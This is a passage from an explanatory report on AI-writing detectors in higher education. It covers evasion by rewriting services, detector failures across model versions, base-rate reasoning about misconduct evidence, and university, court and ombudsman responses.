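When the researchers counted only errors in numbers and names, the services damaged between 11% and 58% of the texts, and ten of the 11 services damaged at least a fifth. Each service lost between 2 and 13 of the 56 numbers. The researchers tested each service on about 20 texts, which is too few to rank the services but enough to show that the problem is common.

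The checking program reported some changes that weren't real and missed some serious errors. AI annotators, not people, validated it, and in the stricter of two checks they judged 84% of its reported changes to be real. One error it missed turned advice to rest for two or three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before. The program counted the number 2 as preserved because it appeared elsewhere in the text.

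Rajendhran and colleagues measured the loss of content another way, by reducing AI texts to outlines and looking for each point again after one service had rewritten the text. They could match only 43% of the points. The method is imprecise, since it matched only 84% when a program had just inserted invisible characters, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the service changed much more than the wording.

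Wang and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well a service evaded detection and how many details it preserved. The service that detectors caught most often still altered details in 11 of the 20 texts. An open model they tested on government texts lost fewer than 3% of the numbers, so rewriting does not have to introduce as many errors as the commercial services did. A student who used one of the commercial services would still have to check every figure and name against the AI draft, which may itself contain errors.

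### When the language model changes

An ordinary chatbot can also make a human draft unrecognisable to a detector, without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (October 2026), Nakajima and Mizuno found that how often this happens depends heavily on which model does the rewriting.

Researchers took 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in PNAS, an American science journal, and had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. The models worked from a summary of each abstract, so they changed more than a light edit would. The researchers then ran Pangram 3.3.2 on a sample of 400 rewrites from each version and on 5,000 human abstracts.

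Pangram flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. It missed 26.5% of the rewrites in the social sciences, 31.4% in the physical sciences, 33.4% in the life sciences and 45.2% in the health sciences. These figures favor Pangram, because a rewrite counted as missed only if Pangram classified it as fully human-written. The pattern is broadly similar in the Notre Dame data, where Pangram flagged polished abstracts more often in theology and political science than in chemistry.

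The differences between model versions were larger. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8% of those by the most recent model in the test. However, there was no significant relationship between a model's release date and the share of its rewrites that Pangram missed.

Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own classifiers to test what happens when a new model is released, setting each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained on a model's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them. Classifiers trained only on rewrites by earlier models from the same company caught at least 85% for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% and 3.8% for the other two. A classifier trained only on GPT-4's rewrites caught at most 0.6% of those by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model in the study.

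Detection also failed in the other direction, with classifiers trained on OpenAI's newest models catching at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. The difference between two models' word frequencies best predicted how well a classifier trained on one would detect the other. Larger differences went with worse detection (rank correlation −0.85).

This helps explain why GPT-5 text could evade classifiers trained on earlier models and yet be the easiest for Pangram to detect, since Pangram had probably trained on GPT-5 text by then. Pangram reported the same problem in its own detector when it released version 3.3 in May 2026, saying that the detector had been labeling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human.

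Training on every model does not fully solve the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers, one for each model, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught at least 98.6% of every model's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. When the 23 classifiers were adjusted together to flag a similarly low share of human abstracts, they still missed one in six of those rewrites.

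Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, so the exact miss rates are out of date. The classifiers are better evidence of a lasting problem, though all the texts were abstracts from one journal. A school that tests a detector can't assume the result will hold after the next major model comes out.

### A correct detection or a false alarm?

Open detectors behave quite differently from Pangram on AI-edited drafts. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) collected 1,800 human-written news articles, stories and web pages. For each one, four small open models wrote a matching new text, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own text. The table shows the share of each kind of text that two detectors flagged at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

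| Detector | New AI text | AI text rewritten by the same model | Human text rewritten by AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |

Rewriting alone therefore caused a drop of only 10 to 13 percentage points. Most of the drop occurred when a person had written the original. Perrone and Romano link the drop both to the text's human origin and to how much the model changed. A plausible explanation is that a rewrite keeps many of the person's choices, such as names, details and the order of events, and these remain hard for a language model to predict.

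Wang and colleagues found a similar failure with newer models. They had two 2026 models rewrite 38 passages from American government agencies in stereotypical AI prose. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.37 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.39, so both usually rated the AI rewrite as more human than the original.

Perrone and Romano count rewritten human text that escapes detection as a miss, so 15% and 31% are poor results by their standard. Shill and Nandi, who had a program paraphrase human text, instead counted every flag as a false positive. A detector that never flagged such text would therefore score 0% on the first test and 100% on the second.

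The studies disagree because nobody has settled how much AI editing makes a text AI-written. Desai and colleagues count any human draft that has passed through a language model as AI prose. In one of their collections, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words, or about 20 words in a 1,000-word essay. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only once the editing passes a certain level. If it labeled that essay human, the researchers would count an error, even though the label fits Pangram's own definition.

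A "mixed" label doesn't show whether an AI program corrected a few sentences or supplied the argument. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, counting this label as AI use greatly increased false positives.

### Who had the ideas and who chose the words

In August 2026, Pangram labeled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's opinion pages, defended the piece, saying it expressed the author's real opinion. Rajendhran and colleagues point out that the label and the defense concern different questions, since Pangram estimates who chose the words and Gigot cared about who had the ideas.

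An essay's argument and its wording can come from different sources. A student may work out an argument and have a chatbot put it into sentences, or take an argument from a chatbot and write it up without further help. A detector that examines wording should flag the first essay but not the second, even at a school that considers the second a worse offence.

Rajendhran and colleagues built a detector, IdeaLens, that tries to judge the ideas:

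1. A language model reduces the document to an outline. Each entry gives the role of a passage, such as an evaluation, and a short description of its content.
2. For training, another model rewords the outline to remove the author's phrasing.
3. A classifier learns from these outlines to predict whether Pangram had labeled the full document as human or AI. The collection contained a million web documents.

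The researchers assumed that in most of these documents the ideas and the wording came from the same source. The classifier gets little of the original wording, so it has to rely mainly on the content. The researchers then tested it on texts whose ideas and wording came from different sources. The table shows the share of these texts it flagged as AI.

| Text | Pangram 4 | IdeaLens |
| --- | --- | --- |
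| Student essays with minor AI corrections | 54.6% | 0.5% |
| Student essays rewritten by AI with the content kept | 94.3% | 2.6% |
| AI text written from the full outline of a human document | 92.4% | 6.8% |
| Stories that people wrote from AI outlines | 8.0% | 68.0% |
| The original AI versions of those stories | 100% | 96.0% |

On a rewritten student essay, both programs can be right. The words are largely the model's and the ideas are the student's.

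IdeaLens flagged a smaller share of texts when more of the plan came from a person. It flagged 94.9% when the AI had only a topic to work from, and a much smaller share when the instructions included the content of the human document. When the full outline came from an AI document instead, it flagged 98.5%, so a detailed plan alone was not enough to avoid detection.

There is much less evidence on AI ideas in human words. It consists of 50 stories by 17 computer scientists. IdeaLens missed about a third of them, mostly stories to which the writers had added their own fantasy or science-fiction elements. IdeaLens also gives only two answers, so it can't properly describe an essay whose ideas came partly from the student and partly from a chatbot. Many essays written with a chatbot's help are probably like this.

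General-purpose chatbots can also judge prose and ideas separately. Desai and colleagues found that, on human drafts that AI had rewritten or polished, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI in 81.2% of cases and the ideas as human in 99.3%. Most models had more difficulty with the reverse case, stories that people wrote from AI outlines. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI in 98% of these stories, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%.

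## What a detector score can prove in a misconduct case

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the company's plagiarism checker. In a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, vice provost Davis (2026) reported that Turnitin had checked 148,547 pieces of student work in the autumn of 2024. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would have wrongly flagged about 1,485 of them. Davis added that a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in "not responsible" findings because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result.

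The figure of 1,485 false flags is an estimate based on an assumed rate, not a count. It also treats every piece of work as human-written, but this matters little, since the estimate would still be about 1,337 if AI had written a tenth of the work. A bigger problem is that Davis doesn't give the total number of flags, so nobody can work out what share of them were wrong.

In a third of the cases, the hearing boards decided that a detector score was not enough evidence. This does not mean that a third of the accused students were innocent, because some may well have used AI. The university had already barred instructors from relying on a detector alone, so the figure mostly shows how often they did it anyway.

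WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records some instructors' complaint that the memo justified the cancellation largely by citing a use of the detector that the rules already prohibited. These instructors had found the detector helpful as a prompt to look further, for example by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. They also had very little warning, because the university dropped the detector mid-semester, when the subscription came up for renewal. Davis replied that most comparable universities don't use detectors, because of false positives and the complaints that follow.

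### The same flag can be strong or weak evidence

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays and a language model wrote 100 of them, a base rate of 10%. The table shows how three detectors would classify these essays.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged essays that are AI-written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
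| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 1% | 4 | 9 | 31% | 9.7% |
| 4% | 0.01% | 4 | 0.09 | 98% | 9.6% |

In the Notre Dame experiment, Pangram and GPTZero caught at most about 4% of AI text after a rewriting service had processed it, though a later version of Pangram did far better on other rewritten texts. Suppose a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 900 human essays and 100 AI essays. It flags nine of the human essays whether or not the AI essays have been reworded. If rewording cuts the number of AI essays it flags from 90 to four, nine of its 13 flags are wrong.

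With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the detector would wrongly flag about one essay in every 11,000. Its flags would be right 98% of the time, even though it would miss 96 of the 100 AI essays in every 1,000.

A clean result from either of the weaker detectors barely lowers the chance that a random essay is AI-written, from 10% before the test to between 9.6% and 9.7% after it. So a detector that misses nearly all AI-written essays can still produce strong evidence against a student when it flags an essay, but a clean result can't clear the student.

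The arithmetic is easier to follow with odds. A flag changes them like this:

odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

The odds that an essay is AI-written start at 1 to 9. A flag from the first detector multiplies them by 90, which gives 10 to 1. A flag from the second multiplies them by 4, and a flag from the third by 400. For a clean result, the multiplier is the share of AI essays missed divided by the share of human essays cleared. That is about 0.1 for the first detector, 0.97 for the second and 0.96 for the third, so a clean result from the second or third barely changes the odds.

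The chance that a flag is right also depends on how many of the essays are AI-written. If only ten of the 1,000 were, the first detector would catch nine of them and wrongly flag about ten human essays, so slightly less than half of its flags would be right. If 500 were AI-written, 99% of its flags would be right.

Nobody knows the base rate of AI misuse in a real class. Freedom of information requests to 131 British universities revealed 6,968 proven cases in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, according to Academic Jobs. This counts only the students universities caught, so the true rate is probably much higher.

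A teacher can raise the base rate by checking only essays that already look suspicious for some other reason. A flag is then more likely to be right than one from a scan of the whole class. The higher base rate already reflects the original suspicion, so the teacher can't count it again as separate evidence.

Real classes also contain both plain and reworded AI text. If half of the 100 AI essays were plain and half were reworded, and the first detector caught 90% of the plain ones and 4% of the reworded ones, it would flag 47 AI essays along with nine human essays. About 84% of its flags would be right. It would miss 53 AI essays, 48 of them reworded, so nearly all the AI users it caught would be students who had not tried to hide what they did.

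### Why 91% may still not be enough

Many disciplinary procedures require only that misconduct be more likely than not. Even under that standard, there are good reasons not to treat a flag that is right 91% of the time as enough to decide the case.

The 91% is an average over everyone a detector flags. The false positive rate for a particular student's kind of writing may be well above the average, as Garland argued, and a misconduct panel usually can't find out whether it is. A panel that punishes students on such evidence also has to accept that about one in 11 of them would be innocent.

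A score also can't settle whether a student broke the rules, since that depends on how much help the assignment allowed. It is hard to predict how legitimate help will change a score. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) describes an October 2026 conference paper in which 13 detectors scored 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English-language editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores than the originals, while others gave the same edited versions lower scores.

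And an accused student has little to reply to, because a percentage comes with no matched source to dispute and no reason to rebut.

Turnitin advises universities not to punish a student based on its AI score alone, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), which quotes the company's current guide.

### What universities have decided

Vanderbilt University was one of the first to stop using a detector, disabling Turnitin's in August 2023 for much the same reason Washington State later gave. According to Token Runner, Vanderbilt students had submitted 75,000 papers in 2022, so at a 1% false positive rate Turnitin could have mislabeled around 750. That worry was reasonable for a product only a few months old with no independent record, but it is a much weaker argument against the best current detectors, which wrongly flagged far fewer than 1% of student essays in most recent tests.

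Other universities have since made the same decision. Yale has disabled Turnitin's AI detection, and the University of Wisconsin–Madison decided not to offer a detector at all. Davis lists six more that have banned Turnitin's detector from misconduct cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington. Accuracy isn't always the only reason. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) gave budget cuts, privacy and equity as reasons for ending its whole Turnitin licence, including the plagiarism checker. The Canadian university had never enabled the AI detector.

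Undark (2025) reported that more than 16,000 institutions with 71 million students license Turnitin's software, including almost three-quarters of California's community colleges and all but one California State University campus. These figures also cover the plagiarism checker, so they don't show how many institutions use AI scores. The University of Melbourne uses them, and maintains that Turnitin is only one piece of evidence. In *The Algorithm on Trial*, an article from the university's student union (UMSU), students dispute this and describe allegations based mainly on the software.

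Unlike Vanderbilt, the University of Chicago gave its teaching staff access to Pangram. The university's *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* says that no detector is perfect but cites research by Jabarian and Imas, both on its own faculty, as evidence that Pangram is the best available. Individual schools and divisions can set their own policies.

The disciplinary committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology does not accept a detector's output as sufficient evidence. In August 2026, the institute's Ad Hoc Committee on AI Use advised instructors not to rely on detectors. MIT (2026) accepts that some are reasonably accurate on text written entirely by AI. The Ad Hoc Committee's main objection was that relying on them would start an arms race, with students buying better rewriting services and teachers buying better detectors, and nobody learning more. It also thought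 that policing would make students and teachers distrust each other.

The MIT committee also thought detectors were unlikely to flag work in which a student used AI to complete an outline or edit a section. This seems right for outlines but doubtful for editing, since Pangram 4 flagged over half of the lightly corrected student essays in the test by Rajendhran and colleagues.

In November 2026, England's university regulator, the Office for Students, published *Making AI work for students*, which similarly concluded that detectors don't identify AI use consistently and reliably, and that it is usually impossible to prove whether a student followed the rules. The researchers drew on published literature and conversations with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. They did not test any detectors, so the conclusion is better evidence of what universities have experienced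 than of how accurate the newest products are.

### A court ruling that was not about accuracy

In January 2026, a New York court annulled Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student had used AI (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber 2026). The student, who is autistic, wrote a history essay in November 2024 with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. The professor gave it a zero and reported the student, who denied the accusation and submitted results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI writing at 0%. The university ordered the student to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected an appeal.

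New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They step in only if a decision had no rational basis or if the university failed to follow its own rules in substance. Marber found fault with Adelphi on both counts:

- The day after the finding, the professor emailed the student to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged the student to contest the result. Marber held that this undermined the accusation on which the finding depended.
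- Adelphi's rules entitled the student to an adviser, and the student didn't get one.
- The integrity officer did not consider the results from the other two detectors.
- The same officer issued the finding and decided the appeal, which made the right to appeal meaningless.

Marber didn't decide whether Turnitin was accurate or whether the student had used AI. With these faults, Adelphi could have lost even if its detector had been excellent. According to Newsday, the university argued that the professor had relied on the essay's content and ten years of experience as a full-time professor, as well as the detector's score.

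Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn universities' misconduct decisions. One trial court ruling, in a case with facts as unusual as the professor's email, doesn't mean that courts will start overturning these decisions whenever a university relies on a detector.

The ruling required Adelphi to consider the two clean results, but not to accept them. One came from ZeroGPT, whose accuracy on unaltered AI text was only 31.3% when Perkins and colleagues tested it in 2023. If a detector catches 31% of AI text and never flags human writing, a clean result lowers the probability of AI authorship from 50% to about 41%. The version the student's parents used a year later may have been better, but a panel could reasonably have considered the result and given it little weight.

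### What the ombudsman expects

In its *Casework note*, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, places the burden of proving misconduct on the university. The university should also tell the student in writing what the suspected breach is and share all the evidence, including the detector's report. Whoever decides the case should understand the strengths and limits of detectors and weigh a score against other information.

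The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, published in July 2025, summarises six cases. In one, Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment and the university held a viva, an oral examination on the work. The student said they had used Google to look up synonyms because English was not their first language. The misconduct panel treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA found no such admission in the transcript. It also criticised the university for not asking to see drafts, which its own procedures required, and for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable on second-language writing. The OIA upheld the complaint only in part, because separate evidence supported a finding that the student had accepted too much help from another person.

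Aformeziem (2026), in *Catching the wrong students*, cites this case and refers to a substantial body of research showing that detectors do worse on such writing. That was true of detectors in 2023, but the evidence on current ones is much more reassuring. The OIA's criticism stands either way, because the OIA faulted the university for never considering the matter and did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy.

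Another complaint came from an autistic student whose essay a detector had flagged. The software had flagged the student's work once before, and that time the university had agreed that the student hadn't used AI. The OIA accepted that the panel had read the essay closely and not just relied on the software. But the panel had not properly considered the student's planning notes, and it had compared the essay with earlier work without showing the student all of the evidence. The university reconsidered the case and decided that there had been no misconduct.

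The panel should have taken the earlier false alarm into account. A detector that has wrongly flagged a student's writing once is more likely to do so again, so a second flag is weaker evidence than a first flag on a student with no such history.

The OIA sometimes rules against students. When a student admitted in a viva to using AI for a dissertation without declaring it, the OIA found no fault with the university for giving a zero. It also rejected a complaint from a business student who had run a marker's feedback through a detector, which flagged part of it as written by AI.

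### The case for keeping detectors

If a university drops its detector, teachers will still suspect some essays. Jisc (2025), the body that supports digital technology in British education, noted that without detectors, many assignments rely solely on human judgement unless universities substantially redesign them. The fair comparison is therefore between a detector and a human marker, whose judgement also has problems.

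In a 2024 University of Reading study by Scarfe and colleagues, markers missed 94% of AI-written exam papers, according to Academic Jobs. At that rate, markers would notice six of the 100 AI essays in the example above. Today's leading detectors do far better on undisguised AI text, catching nearly all of it.

Mellor's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* describes an Open University study in which trained markers detected more AI answers but also wrongly suspected more human ones. (Level 3 is the standard of English A-levels.) The supposed hallmarks of AI writing included superficial answers and a failure to focus on the question, but FE Week points out that weaker students often write like that too. The Open University recommended that institutions focus on designing better questions instead.

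People who use AI a lot are better at recognizing AI writing than people who don't, according to a 2025 paper by Russell and colleagues that Davis cites, but even they could have false positive rates of 4% or more. A marker with a 4% rate would wrongly suspect 36 of the 900 human essays in the example. If the same marker caught 90% of the AI essays, 71% of the essays they suspected would be AI-written, compared with 91% of those the first detector flagged.

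Davis sensibly treats this as a reason not to punish students on suspicion, but it is also an argument for using detectors, at least as a check on teachers' suspicions. A teacher who suspects an essay because the prose seems too polished might drop the matter if a good detector found nothing. That result is reassuring only if the detector rarely misses the kind of AI text the student might have submitted, and a teacher can't be sure of this where rewording is common.

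Detectors also save time. In the first row of the table, a teacher who read only the 99 flagged essays closely would see 90 of the 100 AI-written ones. The instructors at Washington State wanted to keep using detectors this way. This carries some risk, because a teacher who already knows the score may read the essay less fairly and find signs of AI they would otherwise not have noticed.

There is little evidence on whether detectors deter misuse. The University of Chicago suggests only that Pangram may do so. The blog post *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* gives one teacher's results from a sample of 578 student responses. Pangram flagged none of the 278 written before ChatGPT. Among later responses, it labeled 6% as AI or mixed in each term of 2023, 26% in spring 2024, 18% in spring 2025, 42% in autumn 2025 and only 6% in spring 2026.

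In the last change, the number of flagged responses fell from 21 to three, out of about 50 a term. That drop is too large to be due to chance. Successful deterrence could explain it, but so could students continuing to use AI and getting better at disguising it, or the teacher changing the task.

### Draft histories

A record of how a student wrote an essay is evidence a detector can't provide. MIT's committee suggests that instructors could require students to work on platforms that save each version of a document, and to hand in the history with the essay. If the whole text appeared within a few minutes, when comparable work normally takes hours, the teacher could ask the student to explain why. *These teachers fight AI cheating* (Tiku, 2026) reports that the head of the University of Baltimore's writing programme recommended an app that tracks students' activity as they write.

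A record like this can strengthen a weak flag. In the second row of the table, a flag leaves the odds of AI authorship at 4 to 9. Suppose the essay also appeared in the file all at once, and that this happens ten times as often with AI-written essays as with human ones. The odds then become 40 to 9, a probability of about 82%. The factor of ten is invented, and there seems to be no good published estimate of it.

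Multiplying the odds is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. A history and a detector's score are nearly independent, but two detectors' scores may not be, because both detectors can misjudge the same unusual prose. A second flag therefore often adds less evidence than it appears to.

In *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, Goldbach (2026) argues that universities should assess the drafting process, because a rewriting tool can produce a finished text but cannot fake its history. Goldbach sells technology for documenting that process. The claim is too strong, because a history shows how words got into a document, not who thought of them. A history can also make honest students look suspicious. Some draft on paper or in another program and paste in the result, which leaves a history much like that of a student who copied from a chatbot.

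If a university uses a file's metadata as evidence, the OIA advises it to explain what it thinks the metadata shows and let the student respond. The OIA also recommends asking for notes and drafts. These probably help honest students more than their accusers, because six weeks of notes are a good answer to a false flag, but a student without notes may just not have kept them. Requiring students to keep notes and drafts from the start of a course removes that uncertainty, but it means monitoring every student.

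### Oral questions

A viva tests whether students understand what they handed in. It sometimes settles whether they used AI, as when one student admitted using it for a dissertation, but more often the result is open to interpretation.

One university flagged an international student's coursework with Turnitin, held a viva and decided that the student didn't understand the work well enough to have written it. The student objected that they had forgotten the details because so much time had passed since submission. The OIA upheld the complaint. The examiners had asked about the subject but hadn't let the student explain how they did the work, and the university had relied on the viva alone, although it was inconclusive, as the Turnitin result had been.

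A student may do badly in a viva on their own essay because they are nervous or have forgotten it, and a student who has carefully studied an AI-written essay may do well. Nobody has measured how often either error happens, so it is hard to say whether a viva is more reliable than a good detector. A viva does at least give the student questions to answer. The OIA advises examiners to consider how long ago the student finished the work and to ask how they prepared it.

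Goldbach adds that oral exams favour students who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. This is a fair point about using oral exams to mark everyone, and it matters more in a misconduct case, where the student may be autistic, anxious or working in a second language. The autistic student in the OIA's case could not attend the panel because of anxiety, depression and a recent bereavement.

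Oral questioning also takes a lot of staff time. The MIT committee likes the idea of pairing written assignments with conversations in class, but it expects this to require more teaching assistants and possibly smaller classes.

### Supervised work

If students write under supervision, the teacher doesn't have to work out afterwards who wrote the essay. The Office for Students thinks assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective, and some English universities have already moved towards closed-book exams and presentations. Times Higher Education reported that the regulator also urged universities to consider returning to in-person exams (*OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’*, 2026).

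This works only for future assignments. An exam result can't prove who wrote last month's essay. Even a student who did write it may do poorly in the exam, because people write worse under time pressure and without sources.

Exams also measure something narrower than essays do. The MIT committee warned that timed work leaves less room for thought, and that putting more weight on exams gives students less reason to work hard on the long, difficult assignments that teach them the most. It wanted the institute to study software that locks down a student's computer during a test, but called current products buggy, error-prone and too much like surveillance. For now it preferred exams supervised by a person, which need rooms and staff.

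The instructors at Washington State pointed out that the change is hardest for online courses and for programmes built around long written work, where they also found the detector most useful. The memo refers them to a University of Sydney model that separates secure assessments from those in which the university does not try to keep AI out. A department that adopted it would need to secure only some of its assessments and could leave the rest as take-home essays, without accusing anyone based on a detector score.
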